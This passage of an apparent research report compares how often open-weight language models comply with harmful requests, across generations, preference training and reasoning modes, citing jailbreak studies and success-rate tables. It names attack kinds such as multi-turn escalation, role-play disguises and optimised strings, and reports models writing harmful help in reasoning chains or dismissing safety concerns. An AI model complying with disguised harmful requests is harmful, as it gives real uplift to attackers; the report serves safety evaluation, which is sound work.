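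Developers have also begun to train on synthetic refusal data, in which a language model writes large numbers of harmful requests and suitable refusals, so they need fewer human writers. Meta generated adversarial prompts this way for Llama 3 in 2024. Some newer models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models from August 2025, learn to reason about written safety rules before they answer. The two 1.5B models distilled with explicit safety reasoning did far better than DeepSeek's own 1.5B model, which suggests that this training can work even in small models.

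For each of their 15 model families, Wang and colleagues list the training techniques they found in model cards and technical reports. The table shows some of those lists next to the average success rate of their twelve methods.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Release | Post-training methods listed | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly v2 | 2.8 | April 2023 | Fine-tuning | 48.3% |
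| StableLM 2 Chat | 1.6 | February 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation | 68.0% |
| Gemma | 2 | March 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback | 32.3% |
| MiniCPM-2B-dpo | 2.4 | April 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | September 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rejection sampling, direct preference optimisation | 29.1% |
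| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | March 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | April 2025 | Reinforcement learning, distillation | 50.4% |

In rejection sampling, the developer generates several replies to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the best one. StableLM 2 Chat and Phi-4-mini are listed with the same two methods, but their rates differ by 40 points, so knowing which methods a developer used evidently doesn't help much in predicting how safe the model will be. The lists are also incomplete, because developers publish different amounts of detail. For example, Alibaba almost certainly used supervised fine-tuning for Qwen3, though it isn't listed.

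A model's release date shows only which safety methods its developer could have used. When DeepSeek released its distilled models in January 2025, methods for teaching refusals were well known, but the distillation data seems to have contained few safety examples. A comparison that adjusts for date would still count that omission against DeepSeek, which seems right. The adjustment would be less fair to a developer that improved its own safety training every year, because it could attribute part of that improvement to release date.

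### When preference training weakens refusals

The MiniCPM family, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Tsinghua University, allows an unusually clean comparison because two versions of its 2.4B model have the same size and release date. One had only supervised fine-tuning, while the other also went through direct preference optimisation. Average attack success was 41.7% for the first version and 60.5% for the second. Direct requests succeeded 18.6% of the time on the first and 45.7% on the second, and the success rate of one attack that adds an optimised string rose from 12.9% to 50.0%. Gradual escalation over several messages succeeded 47.1% of the time on both.

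H2O.ai released similar pairs for its 1.8B Danube models. The added stage raised average attack success from 53.3% to 62.7% for the first generation and from 55.7% to 62.7% for the second. But compliance with direct requests barely changed in the first generation (61.4% and 60.0%), and gradual escalation worked less often on the second-generation model after the added stage. Wang and colleagues found that models with supervised fine-tuning alone were 10% to 40% more robust than their counterparts in most cases.

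Wang and colleagues noticed that models with the extra stage often began by refusing and then complied. They suggest that the preference data rewarded general helpfulness and contained too few harmful requests. This is plausible given the formula above. If the preferred replies are mostly full answers and the rejected ones include hedges and refusals, training makes refusals less likely, and nothing in the loss limits that effect to harmless requests.

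This is a problem with the data more than with the method. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4-mini also went through direct preference optimisation and were among the safest models in the study. A developer can use the same loss to strengthen refusals by including harmful requests in its comparisons and marking the refusal as the better reply.

### Successive generations at a similar size

Comparing generations of one model family at nearly the same size keeps the developer and parameter count roughly fixed while the release date changes. Wang and colleagues' results allow four such comparisons, although the study was not designed for them.

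| Model | Parameters (billions) | Release | Direct request | Automatically rewritten templates | Average of all twelve methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5 | February 2024 | 11.4% | 25.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 | June 2024 | 10.0% | 41.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | September 2024 | 12.9% | 58.6% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | April 2025 | 35.7% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| Gemma | 2 | March 2024 | 14.3% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
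| Gemma 1.1 | 2 | March 2024 | 24.3% | 21.4% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | July 2024 | 11.4% | 85.7% | 38.4% |
| Phi-3-mini (128k) | 3.8 | April 2024 | 17.1% | 32.9% | 36.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | March 2025 | 14.3% | 4.3% | 27.5% |
| SmolLM | 1.7 | July 2024 | 71.4% | 24.3% | 58.5% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 | February 2025 | 44.3% | 61.4% | 52.8% |

Qwen's average harmful compliance dipped slightly with Qwen2 and then rose, while Gemma's rose with each release. Differences of two or three points between successive releases could be chance, especially since retraining the same 1B model with a different random seed can change how often attacks succeed. Even so, neither series shows any sign that newer models were safer. Phi and SmolLM did improve, Phi by about nine points and SmolLM by about six.

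The averages combine larger changes in opposite directions. Attacks with rewritten templates succeeded against the first 2B Gemma 7.1% of the time and against Gemma 2 85.7% of the time. The rise is too large to be chance, and it resembles what happens when size increases among very small models. Gemma 2 probably understands long prompts much better than its predecessor. SmolLM2 likewise refuses direct requests more often than SmolLM but complies with rewritten templates far more often. For very small models, a later release date can have much the same effect as a larger parameter count.

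Another possible cause of Qwen3's high compliance with direct requests is that, unlike earlier Qwen generations, it can reason before it answers and does so by default. The Qwen results are also mixed at 4 billion parameters. Average compliance fell from 44.2% for Qwen1.5 to 40.5% for Qwen3, but compliance with direct requests doubled from 11.4% to 22.9%.

These models are all small. The most detailed comparison of generations for larger models is Mitra (2026), *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. Mitra used a program that starts with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and repeatedly alters them, keeping the most successful version for each combination of disguise and type of harm. A Llama 3.1 8B judge counted an attack as successful if the reply was both harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran the program three times against each model, with different random seeds.

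| Generation | Parameters (billions) | Evolved attacks | Plain HarmBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 did worst and Gemma 4 best, and every run against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With three runs per model, a permutation test cannot produce a p-value below 0.10, so Mitra does not claim statistical significance. The plain requests give some independent support, because with 400 requests per model, the gap between 5.2% and 11.3% is about three standard errors, more than the choice of requests would be likely to produce.

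Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images, and Mitra suggests that the change of architecture disrupted earlier safety training. Changes to the post-training recipe or greater capability could also explain the result. Size is another confounder, because the models grow at every step. Gemma 4 has more than four times as many parameters as Gemma 1, so its good result may be partly due to size. The judge's labels are also uncertain. When a larger Llama model rechecked 46 replies that the judge had called harmful, it agreed on 34 of them. It agreed more often on cybercrime (18 of 21) than on misinformation (6 of 9), and misinformation accounts for much of Gemma 3's rise.

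Mitra's results are evidence against treating a developer's safety record as fixed. All four models come from Google, but attacks succeeded nearly three times as often against the third generation as against the fourth. Cisco based its explanation, which cites Google's priorities, on the generation that Mitra found most vulnerable.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found more stable behaviour, with models differing less within a family than between families, even over several generations. On ToxiGen, a public set of statements about minority groups, harmful compliance stayed below 0.12% from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, while the share of harmless requests that the models refused rose from 6.6% to 8.6%. Qwen models refused few harmless requests in every generation and complied slightly less with harmful ones over time. Because Llama's harmful compliance started near zero, ToxiGen can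 show that it did not get worse but can't show improvement. A harder test might have separated the generations.

Refusal rates can also fall between generations. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models that accept images and found that refusals rose for Qwen and fell slightly for Mistral's Pixtral. The newer Pixtral is also larger, so the two Pixtral models differ in more than release date.

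### Attacks that developers already know

Developers can use published attacks for adversarial training of later models. Wang and colleagues used one kind of attack to train three small models that had done badly in their main test. The average success rate across all twelve attack methods fell from 58% to 10%. The attack used in training stopped working altogether and similar ones almost did, but gradual escalation over several messages worked about as well as before.

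A model released after an attack became popular may resist that attack without resisting unfamiliar ones. If a tester compares an older Llama with a newer Qwen using attacks that became well known between the two releases, part of Qwen's advantage could come from its developer having been able to train against them. Llama's developer could not have done so, however much it cared about safety.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, found that disguising requests raised the rate of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. But Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, all open-weight models released in 2026, gave unsafe replies less often when the request was disguised. One plausible reason is that these models recognise the disguise itself and refuse. If so, their low rates on these older attacks are weak evidence of how they would handle new ones.

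The average increase of 7.57 points was also much smaller than the 19.8 points in the benchmark's previous version. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against reading this as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judges all changed between versions. The same caution applies to comparisons of published attack success rates from different years.

Reusing stored attack prompts is also a poor way to test whether a newer model is safer, because prompts tuned to one model seem to work badly on any other. When Mitra took prompts evolved against one Gemma generation and replayed them on the others, 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded, compared with 12.3% to 33.7% on the model they were made for. Only 2.4% of attacks made for Gemma 3 succeeded against Gemma 4, but newer prompts also mostly failed on older models, so this is weak evidence that Google fixed the weaknesses. Running the attack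 method afresh against each model avoids this problem.

### Benchmark prompts in training data

Benchmarks such as HarmBench publish their requests so that others can repeat the test. Developers can then train on them, deliberately or not. The requests may appear in web pages used for pretraining, or in collections of harmful prompts downloaded for refusal training. Older models finished training before the benchmark appeared, so they could not have been trained on its requests.

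If training on a public benchmark request teaches a model to refuse that whole kind of request, the model really is safer. Its score is misleading only if it has learned to refuse just those wordings, and so behaves worse elsewhere than on the benchmark.

Testers can look for this by writing new requests on the same subjects. A fall in the score is not enough, since the new requests may simply be harder. The fall has to be larger for models that could have seen the public requests than for models that could not. With s for a safety score, the estimate is

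E = [s_new(public) − s_new(fresh)] − [s_old(public) − s_old(fresh)],

where the "old" model finished training before the benchmark came out and the "new" one finished afterwards. If the fresh requests are equally much harder for both models, that difficulty cancels out and E measures exposure.

The best data on release date come from *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026), which rewrote AIR-BENCH 2024, a public benchmark covering 314 kinds of risk. The study scored each reply 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, and used the same judge for the old and new requests. These are the English-language results for the open-weight models with published sizes or well-known releases.

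| Model | Public 2024 requests | Newly written requests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |

The choice of requests changes the ranking. Kimi K2 scores 0.20 higher than Llama 3.3 70B on the public requests but 0.02 lower on the new ones. The choice also changes the apparent progress within a family. DeepSeek V3.2, which came out almost a year after R1 and has about the same number of parameters, leads R1 by 0.10 on the public requests but by only 0.04 on the new ones.

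Llama 3 8B can serve as the old model because Meta released it in April 2024, a few months before AIR-BENCH 2024 appeared. Its score fell by 0.09, which exposure can't explain. Subtracting that drop leaves E at 0.11 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.10 for Kimi K2, consistent with some exposure. For Llama 3.3 70B, released after the benchmark, E is −0.12. Exposure can't be negative, so the new requests can't have been harder by the same amount for every model. Half of them open with an appeal to authority, which probably affects some models more than others. The same differences between models could also produce the positive estimates, so the evidence for exposure is suggestive at most.

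Other tests with fresh prompts have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models, which classify requests as safe or unsafe. Accuracy for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B dropped from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suggests that public prompts had leaked into training data. But many of the new prompts present the harmful request as research or business work, which makes them harder for any model to classify. The study also tested only classifiers, not chat models.

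*SSP-Bench* (2026) also reports a large gap. Five widely used models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, scored at least 93% on a fixed safety leaderboard but refused fewer than 70% of newly generated harmful prompts. *SSP-Bench* points to the way the leaderboard is built, rather than to the models' earlier exposure to its prompts. The leaderboard averages refusal tests with other kinds of safety test, and only the refusal tests rank models in roughly the same order as the new prompts do.

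Rewriting existing requests doesn't isolate the effect of familiar phrasing either. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) gave 15 open-weight models harmful requests that had been reworded, framed persuasively or disguised in the style of a jailbreak, and the models refused only 32% of them. Persuasion and disguise can lower refusal even when a model has never seen the original request, so earlier exposure to the original need not explain the low rate.

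The low rate also does not show that newer models depend more on familiar wording than older ones, which would bias a comparison by date. Mitra's plain requests offer a small check. HarmBench appeared in February 2024, at about the same time as Gemma 1, so only the later generations could have trained on it. If exposure had a strong effect, Gemma 3 should have complied with fewer of those requests than Gemma 1, but it complied with about twice as many. Exposure may still have improved Gemma 3's score, but not enough to hide the decline.

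A better test would give newer models both the public requests and new ones that are equally hard for earlier models. Until someone does this for several families, a newer model's lead on a well-known benchmark should count for less than the same lead on unpublished requests. Exposure is less worrying in Cisco's test because its prompts are private.

### Security of generated code

Newer models have also improved on an outcome that involves no harmful requests. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether code written by language models contains security weaknesses. The study covered 32 models from seven families, five of them open-weight, with three successive releases per family. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, 380,800 in all. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another attacked it to see whether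 it was secure.

In every family, the newest release wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest did. The gap between how often code worked and how often it was also secure narrowed in every family, at least under one way of counting attempts, but it didn't close in any of them. An earlier study of GPT, Claude and Llama found no narrowing for Llama, its only open-weight family. That result doesn't seem to apply to open-weight models in general, since the gap narrowed for all five open-weight families in the newer study.

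Size and release date are confounded here too. DeepSeek's flagship grew from 671 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion over the three releases, and Z.ai's GLM grew from 355 billion to 744 billion. Moonshot's Kimi also improved but stayed at about one trillion, so size can't explain all of the gains. The tasks are ordinary programming requests that a model has no reason to refuse, so the safer code probably comes from better programming ability and is little evidence of whether newer models comply with fewer harmful requests.

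## Reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model

A model in reasoning mode may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer. Developers add this ability mainly to make models better at mathematics and programming, but it also changes how often they comply with harmful requests. In one test, two versions of the same model differed by more than 40 points. Comparing such pairs shows the effect of reasoning fairly directly, because the developer and parameter count stay the same.

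### How open-weight models come to reason

Alibaba's Qwen3 models use the same parameters to reply with or without reasoning, and a control word in the prompt selects the mode. Developers typically teach a model to obey the control word through supervised fine-tuning, according to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025). Refusals may carry over poorly from one mode to the other. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that safety training can act mainly on the opening words of a reply. In reasoning mode, those words belong to the chain of thought, so a model that learned to refuse immediately may not do so.

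DeepSeek trained R1 separately from its chat model V3, starting from the same pretrained model, so R1 did not inherit V3's refusals and its safety depends on its own later training. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 shows how much this later training can matter. The institute trained several 7B versions by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, each for a different goal. When Latif and colleagues tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, the version trained to follow instructions gave unsafe answers 10.3% of the time, the mathematics version 35.1%, and the version with general training 55.7%, compared with 39.0% for the pretrained model.

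DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models from other developers, and the effect on refusals depends on the starting model. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeChain* that the 70B version started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse, while the 8B version started from the base Llama 3.1 model. The 70B model could lose refusals during distillation, because fine-tuning can weaken them even when the new data contain nothing harmful. The 8B model refused little to begin with and could only learn to refuse from the new data.

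### One model with reasoning on and off

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, February 2026), a study from Peking University, mainly examined protective system prompts, but it included Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B, each with and without reasoning.

Each model received the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public benchmark, first directly and then in six disguised forms, for a total of 3,120 disguised requests per model. The disguises were simple and widely known, such as role-play, poetry and instructions not to refuse. Qwen3Guard, an 8B judge model, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The researchers repeated the test with 300 requests from HarmBench. The table gives the share of safe replies when the models had no protective system prompt.

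| Model | Requests | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench, direct | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench, disguised | 75.6% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench, disguised | 64.3% | 41.9% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | AdvBench, direct | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | AdvBench, disguised | 84.3% | 42.1% |

Reasoning multiplied Qwen3-8B's odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.9 under attack and by almost as much on direct requests. The unsafe rate rose much more in percentage points under attack because the direct rate started near zero, at about 5 unsafe replies in 520 against 14 with reasoning. Those counts are too small to estimate the change in odds on direct requests precisely. Pangu's increase on direct requests, from about one unsafe reply to 130, is far too large to be chance.

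The gap also depends on the system prompt. When Wang, Yang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that it was a safe assistant that should refuse harmful requests, its safe-reply rate on disguised AdvBench requests rose to 98.8% without reasoning and 90.8% with it. That narrowed the gap from about 24 points to 8.

Other tests of Qwen3 found smaller effects. Latif and colleagues used SORRY-Bench and 1,200 requests from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, which includes disguised ones, with Llama Guard 3 as judge. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

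| Qwen3 size | Latif and colleagues, off | Latif and colleagues, on | *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, off | *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 14B | not tested | not tested | 32.3% | 35.6% |
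| 32B | not tested | not tested | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Reasoning raised the unsafe rate in all seven comparisons. In Latif and colleagues' paired tests, the increases at the three smaller sizes were statistically significant, and the increase at 8B fell just short (p = 0.0535). For the 8B model, reasoning multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by about 1.1 in their test and 1.3 on WildJailbreak, well below the 2.9 under attack in the Peking University study. The three studies used different requests and judges, and may have scored different amounts of the reply, so the size of the effect for this model is uncertain.

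Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a less uniform pattern in *SafeRBench*. They put 1,128 harmful questions to Qwen3 models in both modes, and a language model rated the risk of each answer from 0 to 3. Reasoning made the 0.6B model riskier, as in Latif and colleagues' test, but it made mid-sized models safer and more likely to refuse. At 235B, reasoning again made answers riskier. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to help, in which the model treats a harmful request as a legitimate hypothetical.

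The studies may disagree about mid-sized models because they used different requests. Reasoning may help a capable model recognize the purpose of a plainly harmful question but make it more likely to answer a disguised one. Latif and colleagues used plain requests and found no benefit at 4B or 8B, which weakens this explanation a little. Gao and colleagues measured how severe the answers were as well as how often models refused, so reasoning could have lowered average severity without lowering the number of unsafe answers.

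Qwen3's reasoning switch is an imperfect control. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* found that on a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens with reasoning off, against 11,394 with it on. The model may do some reasoning in both modes. If so, comparing the two modes understates the effect of reasoning.

Reasoning probably explains only a small part of the jump in compliance between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 at the smallest size. In the small-model study by Wang, He and colleagues, compliance with direct requests rose by about 23 points, but in Latif and colleagues' test, turning reasoning on added about six points at 0.6B.

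### DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning relatives

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with V3, and the distilled 70B model with Llama 3.3 70B. It also included OpenAI's o3-mini, a closed reasoning model. GPT-4o judged most of the replies. The table shows the share of replies judged safe. For disguised requests, this share is converted from the attack success rate.

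| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1 distilled 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-BENCH 2024, many kinds of risk | 52.9% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Disguised requests | 17.9% | 25.4% | 15.4% | 26.1% | 43.4% |

Distillation lowered safety on the first three rows, but on disguised requests the distilled model did better than Llama by 7.5 points, a gap that chance would not easily produce with 810 prompts. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues' statement that distillation lowered safety in all their tests. R1 beat V3 on the broad benchmark and on disguised requests but did worse on both cybersecurity tests. Someone comparing DeepSeek with Meta could make DeepSeek look better or worse by picking a different model and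 test.

A yes-or-no label also doesn't measure how severe an unsafe reply is. For requests that both models in a pair answered unsafely, Zhou and colleagues used reward models to score how helpful the replies were. The reasoning models' replies scored higher and were usually more detailed and better organised. Two families with the same harmful compliance rate may therefore differ in how much harm their replies could do.

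Jiang and colleagues found a similar result for the 70B pair using a different method. They had GPT-4o judge which reply was safer in each of 350 pairs selected by a safety classifier. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct won 45.7% of the comparisons and the distilled model won 32.3%. The distilled model did much better against the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, so distillation seems to have weakened Meta's refusal training without erasing it. Because the classifier selected the pairs, these figures can't serve as overall compliance rates.

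Later models show smaller losses in safety. OLMo 3's 7B Instruct and Think models were trained from the same pretrained model. The final Instruct model gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of SORRY-Bench requests and 9.8% of AILuminate requests, compared with 7.6% and 15.3% for Think. The SORRY-Bench gap was wider right after supervised fine-tuning (3.0% for Instruct and 8.9% for Think), which suggests that it came from the examples each model was trained on. Latif and colleagues caution that the two models differ in training data and objectives, so reasoning may not be the cause.

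VibeThinker-3B, a 2026 reasoning model from the Chinese company Weibo, started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. Reasoning training made it somewhat less safe than its parent. In a test separate from their main audit, with 200 harmful requests and eight replies to each, Latif and colleagues judged 15.4% of VibeThinker-3B's replies unsafe, against 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. In the main audit, however, its answers were unsafe less often than those of Meta's non-reasoning Llama 3.2 3B (18.3% against 21.8% on AILuminate).

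### Scoring the chain of thought

A reasoning model can write harmful material in its chain of thought and then refuse in its answer. Latif and colleagues therefore score the two parts separately. If h is 1 when a judge finds harmful help in a piece of text and 0 otherwise, then

h_any = max(h_chain, h_answer),

so a reply counts as unsafe if either part does.

This rule can only raise a reasoning model's unsafe rate, and it leaves a non-reasoning model's rate unchanged because there is no chain to score. In the Qwen3 tests, turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.2 points when the judge read only the answers, and by 5.2 to 13.4 points when it also read the chain.

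The difference can be much larger for DeepSeek's models. Jiang and colleagues judged reasoning chains and answers separately for R1 and its distilled versions. On StrongReject's 310 policy-violating requests, 36.5% of answers were unsafe, but 58.9% of replies contained harm in the answer, the chain or both. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 43.0% and about 51%. Zhou and colleagues also found chains less safe than answers on all four benchmarks where they compared the two.

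There is a good case for counting the reasoning chain when a model is open-weight, because anyone who runs the model can read it. Zhou and colleagues describe R1 giving real help with an attack on a computer network in its chain before declining in its answer. In a milder pattern among flagged chains, the model recognised the risk early and steered towards safer advice, mentioning only general information along the way. Reporting both rates lets readers distinguish what a model writes in its chain from what it tells the user in its answer.

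Wang, Yang and colleagues do not say whether their judge read the reasoning chains, but their results for Pangu suggest it may have. With reasoning on, Pangu refused 86.2% of direct requests, yet only 75.0% of its replies were scored safe, so at least 11% were refusals that were scored unsafe. Harmful chains followed by refusals would produce this gap. Two non-reasoning models in the study also had more refusals than safe replies, but by less than three points. If the judge did read the chains, part of Pangu's 25-point fall in safe replies to direct requests comes from the scoring rule.

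A reasoning model can also reach its length limit before it finishes thinking, which leaves some requests unanswered. VibeThinker-3B answered only 63.8% of AILuminate requests. Latif and colleagues excluded the unanswered requests and got an unsafe rate of 18.3%. Counting them as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%, even though the model had not refused them.

### Why reasoning can weaken refusals

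Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that each step of reasoning is another point at which a disguised request could lead the model to comply. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen3-4B refused to recommend a risky leveraged trading strategy for GameStop shares when reasoning was off, but began working out how to meet the request when it was on. This is one pair of replies to a fairly mild request, so it only illustrates the idea.

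Zhou and colleagues found that R1 failed on disguised harmful requests in several ways. Sometimes its reasoning mentioned a danger but R1 complied anyway, and sometimes the reasoning raised a concern and then dismissed it because of the disguise. In other cases the reasoning never addressed safety. That last pattern fits a different explanation, that the developer's refusal training didn't cover the chain of thought.

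Jiang and colleagues varied the chain of thought in DeepSeek's distilled models without changing the parameters. They forced the models to answer after an empty chain, one short sentence of thought, or a chain extended well beyond its natural end. The table shows the share of safe replies on StrongReject.

| Distilled model | Normal reasoning | Empty chain | Very short chain | Extended chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
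| 1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| 7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| 8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| 14B | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
| 32B | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| 70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

With an empty reasoning chain, even the 1.5B model gave almost no unsafe replies. Some of the improvement arises because an empty chain has nothing harmful for the judge to flag. But with normal reasoning, more than a third of the final answers were themselves unsafe, so most of the remaining improvement must come from safer answers. The models evidently could avoid harmful replies, but their usual reasoning made them less likely to. These results weaken the claim that DeepSeek's distilled models comply with harmful requests mainly because they never learned to refuse. However, a high rate of safe replies doesn't show how useful the replies were.

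Extending the chain also made every model safer, so longer reasoning is not harmful in itself. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* that the chains behind safe replies often included a step where the model questioned whether the request broke its rules, while those behind unsafe replies almost never did. This questioning was also the step most likely to come just before a turn towards refusal.

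They then inserted short safety reminders into the chain while the model was reasoning and scored only the final answer. On HarmBench, the share of safe answers from DeepSeek's distilled 7B model rose from 45.0% to 90.5%. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation alone because it changes the chain but not the model's parameters. It suggests that reasoning weakens refusals mainly when the chain covers how to do the task but not whether to do it.

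### Models trained to reason about safety

Developers can train a model to consider whether a request is harmful before answering. OpenAI does this with written safety rules and calls the method deliberative alignment. OpenAI's o3-mini was the safest model in every row of Zhou and colleagues' table, although the model is closed and they could not see all its safety mechanisms. It also refused 7.2% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 2.0% to 4.4% for the four open-weight models.

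OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models in a similar way, and gpt-oss-20b was among the safest models in both ADL's and Cisco's tests. Neither test included a gpt-oss model without reasoning, so the results can't show whether reasoning about rules made gpt-oss-20b safer. OpenAI's other safety training or the model's small number of active parameters could also explain its results.

Researchers have tested the effect more directly by adding safety training to existing reasoning models. Among the published results that Latif and colleagues collected, fine-tuning on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 curated examples of safety reasoning, raised the average safe rate of DeepSeek's distilled 7B model over four benchmarks from 45.4% to 93.3%. In another study, better examples of safety reasoning cut the same model's average attack success rate from 63.3% to 6.7%.

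Jiang and colleagues got a weaker result. They fine-tuned the distilled 7B model on 40,000 examples that contained a chain of thought, and its safe-reply rate on StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 53.4%. Its score on a coding test held steady. Fine-tuning on safe replies to the same requests without a chain of thought raised the safe-reply rate to 95.2%, but the coding score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. A developer may therefore have to choose between stronger refusals and the abilities that reasoning was meant to provide.

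That trade-off is not inevitable. Latif and colleagues retrained VibeThinker-3B with only 30 different requests, half of them harmless, and rewarded it for safe chains of thought as well as safe answers. Its unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, about the same as its non-reasoning parent's, while its mathematics score hardly changed. The same AI model supplied the training rewards and judged the final test, and the researchers had tested earlier versions on the same requests, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

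### What reasoning does to family rankings

A family can rank lower simply because the tester ran its model in reasoning mode. In the Peking University pairs, Pangu beat Qwen3 by about 9 points on disguised AdvBench requests with reasoning off in both models, and Qwen3 beat Pangu by about 10 with reasoning on in both. Pangu led by 32 points when only Qwen3 had reasoning on, and Qwen3 led by more than 33 when only Pangu did. Each developer's work on its model was the same in all four comparisons.

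Cisco's table includes four models that can reason and four that can't, and their average multi-turn attack success rates are almost equal, at 63.5% and 65.0%. Reasoning ability therefore does not explain the overall ranking, but it could still have affected individual positions, such as the order of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3, whose rates are very close.

Distilled models also make it unclear which family a tester is measuring. For instance, the 1.5B model that ADL ranked as DeepSeek-R1 was probably the distilled version built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math. A low score for it could reflect Alibaba's starting model, DeepSeek's distillation data, the reasoning itself or the very small size. Such a score is weak evidence about the full R1, which gave safe replies to 84.7% of StrongReject requests in Jiang and colleagues' test, compared with 19.2% for the 1.5B version.

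Testing every family with reasoning off would make the comparison more even, but it would ignore the developer's choice of default. Alibaba ships Qwen3 with reasoning on, and most users will probably leave it on. Testers who want to measure the risk users face should therefore use the default setting and count the extra unsafe replies against Alibaba. If the aim is to judge how well a developer taught its models to refuse, testers need both modes and should compare families within each. A model without a switch, such as R1, has no exact non-reasoning counterpart, and V3 is only a rough substitute because DeepSeek post-trained it separately.

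## How scoring errors vary with model size

All judges mislabel some replies. If a judge made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates on every model, the measured rates would be wrong, but the models would usually keep their order. A judge that makes more mistakes on some models can create a gap between two equally safe models or hide a real one. Small models write more garbled and off-topic replies than large ones, so judges may well make more mistakes on small models.

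### Equal accuracy, unequal rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. Some testers count a request as successful if any of 50 replies is harmful, while others check a single reply. Comparing their rates is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

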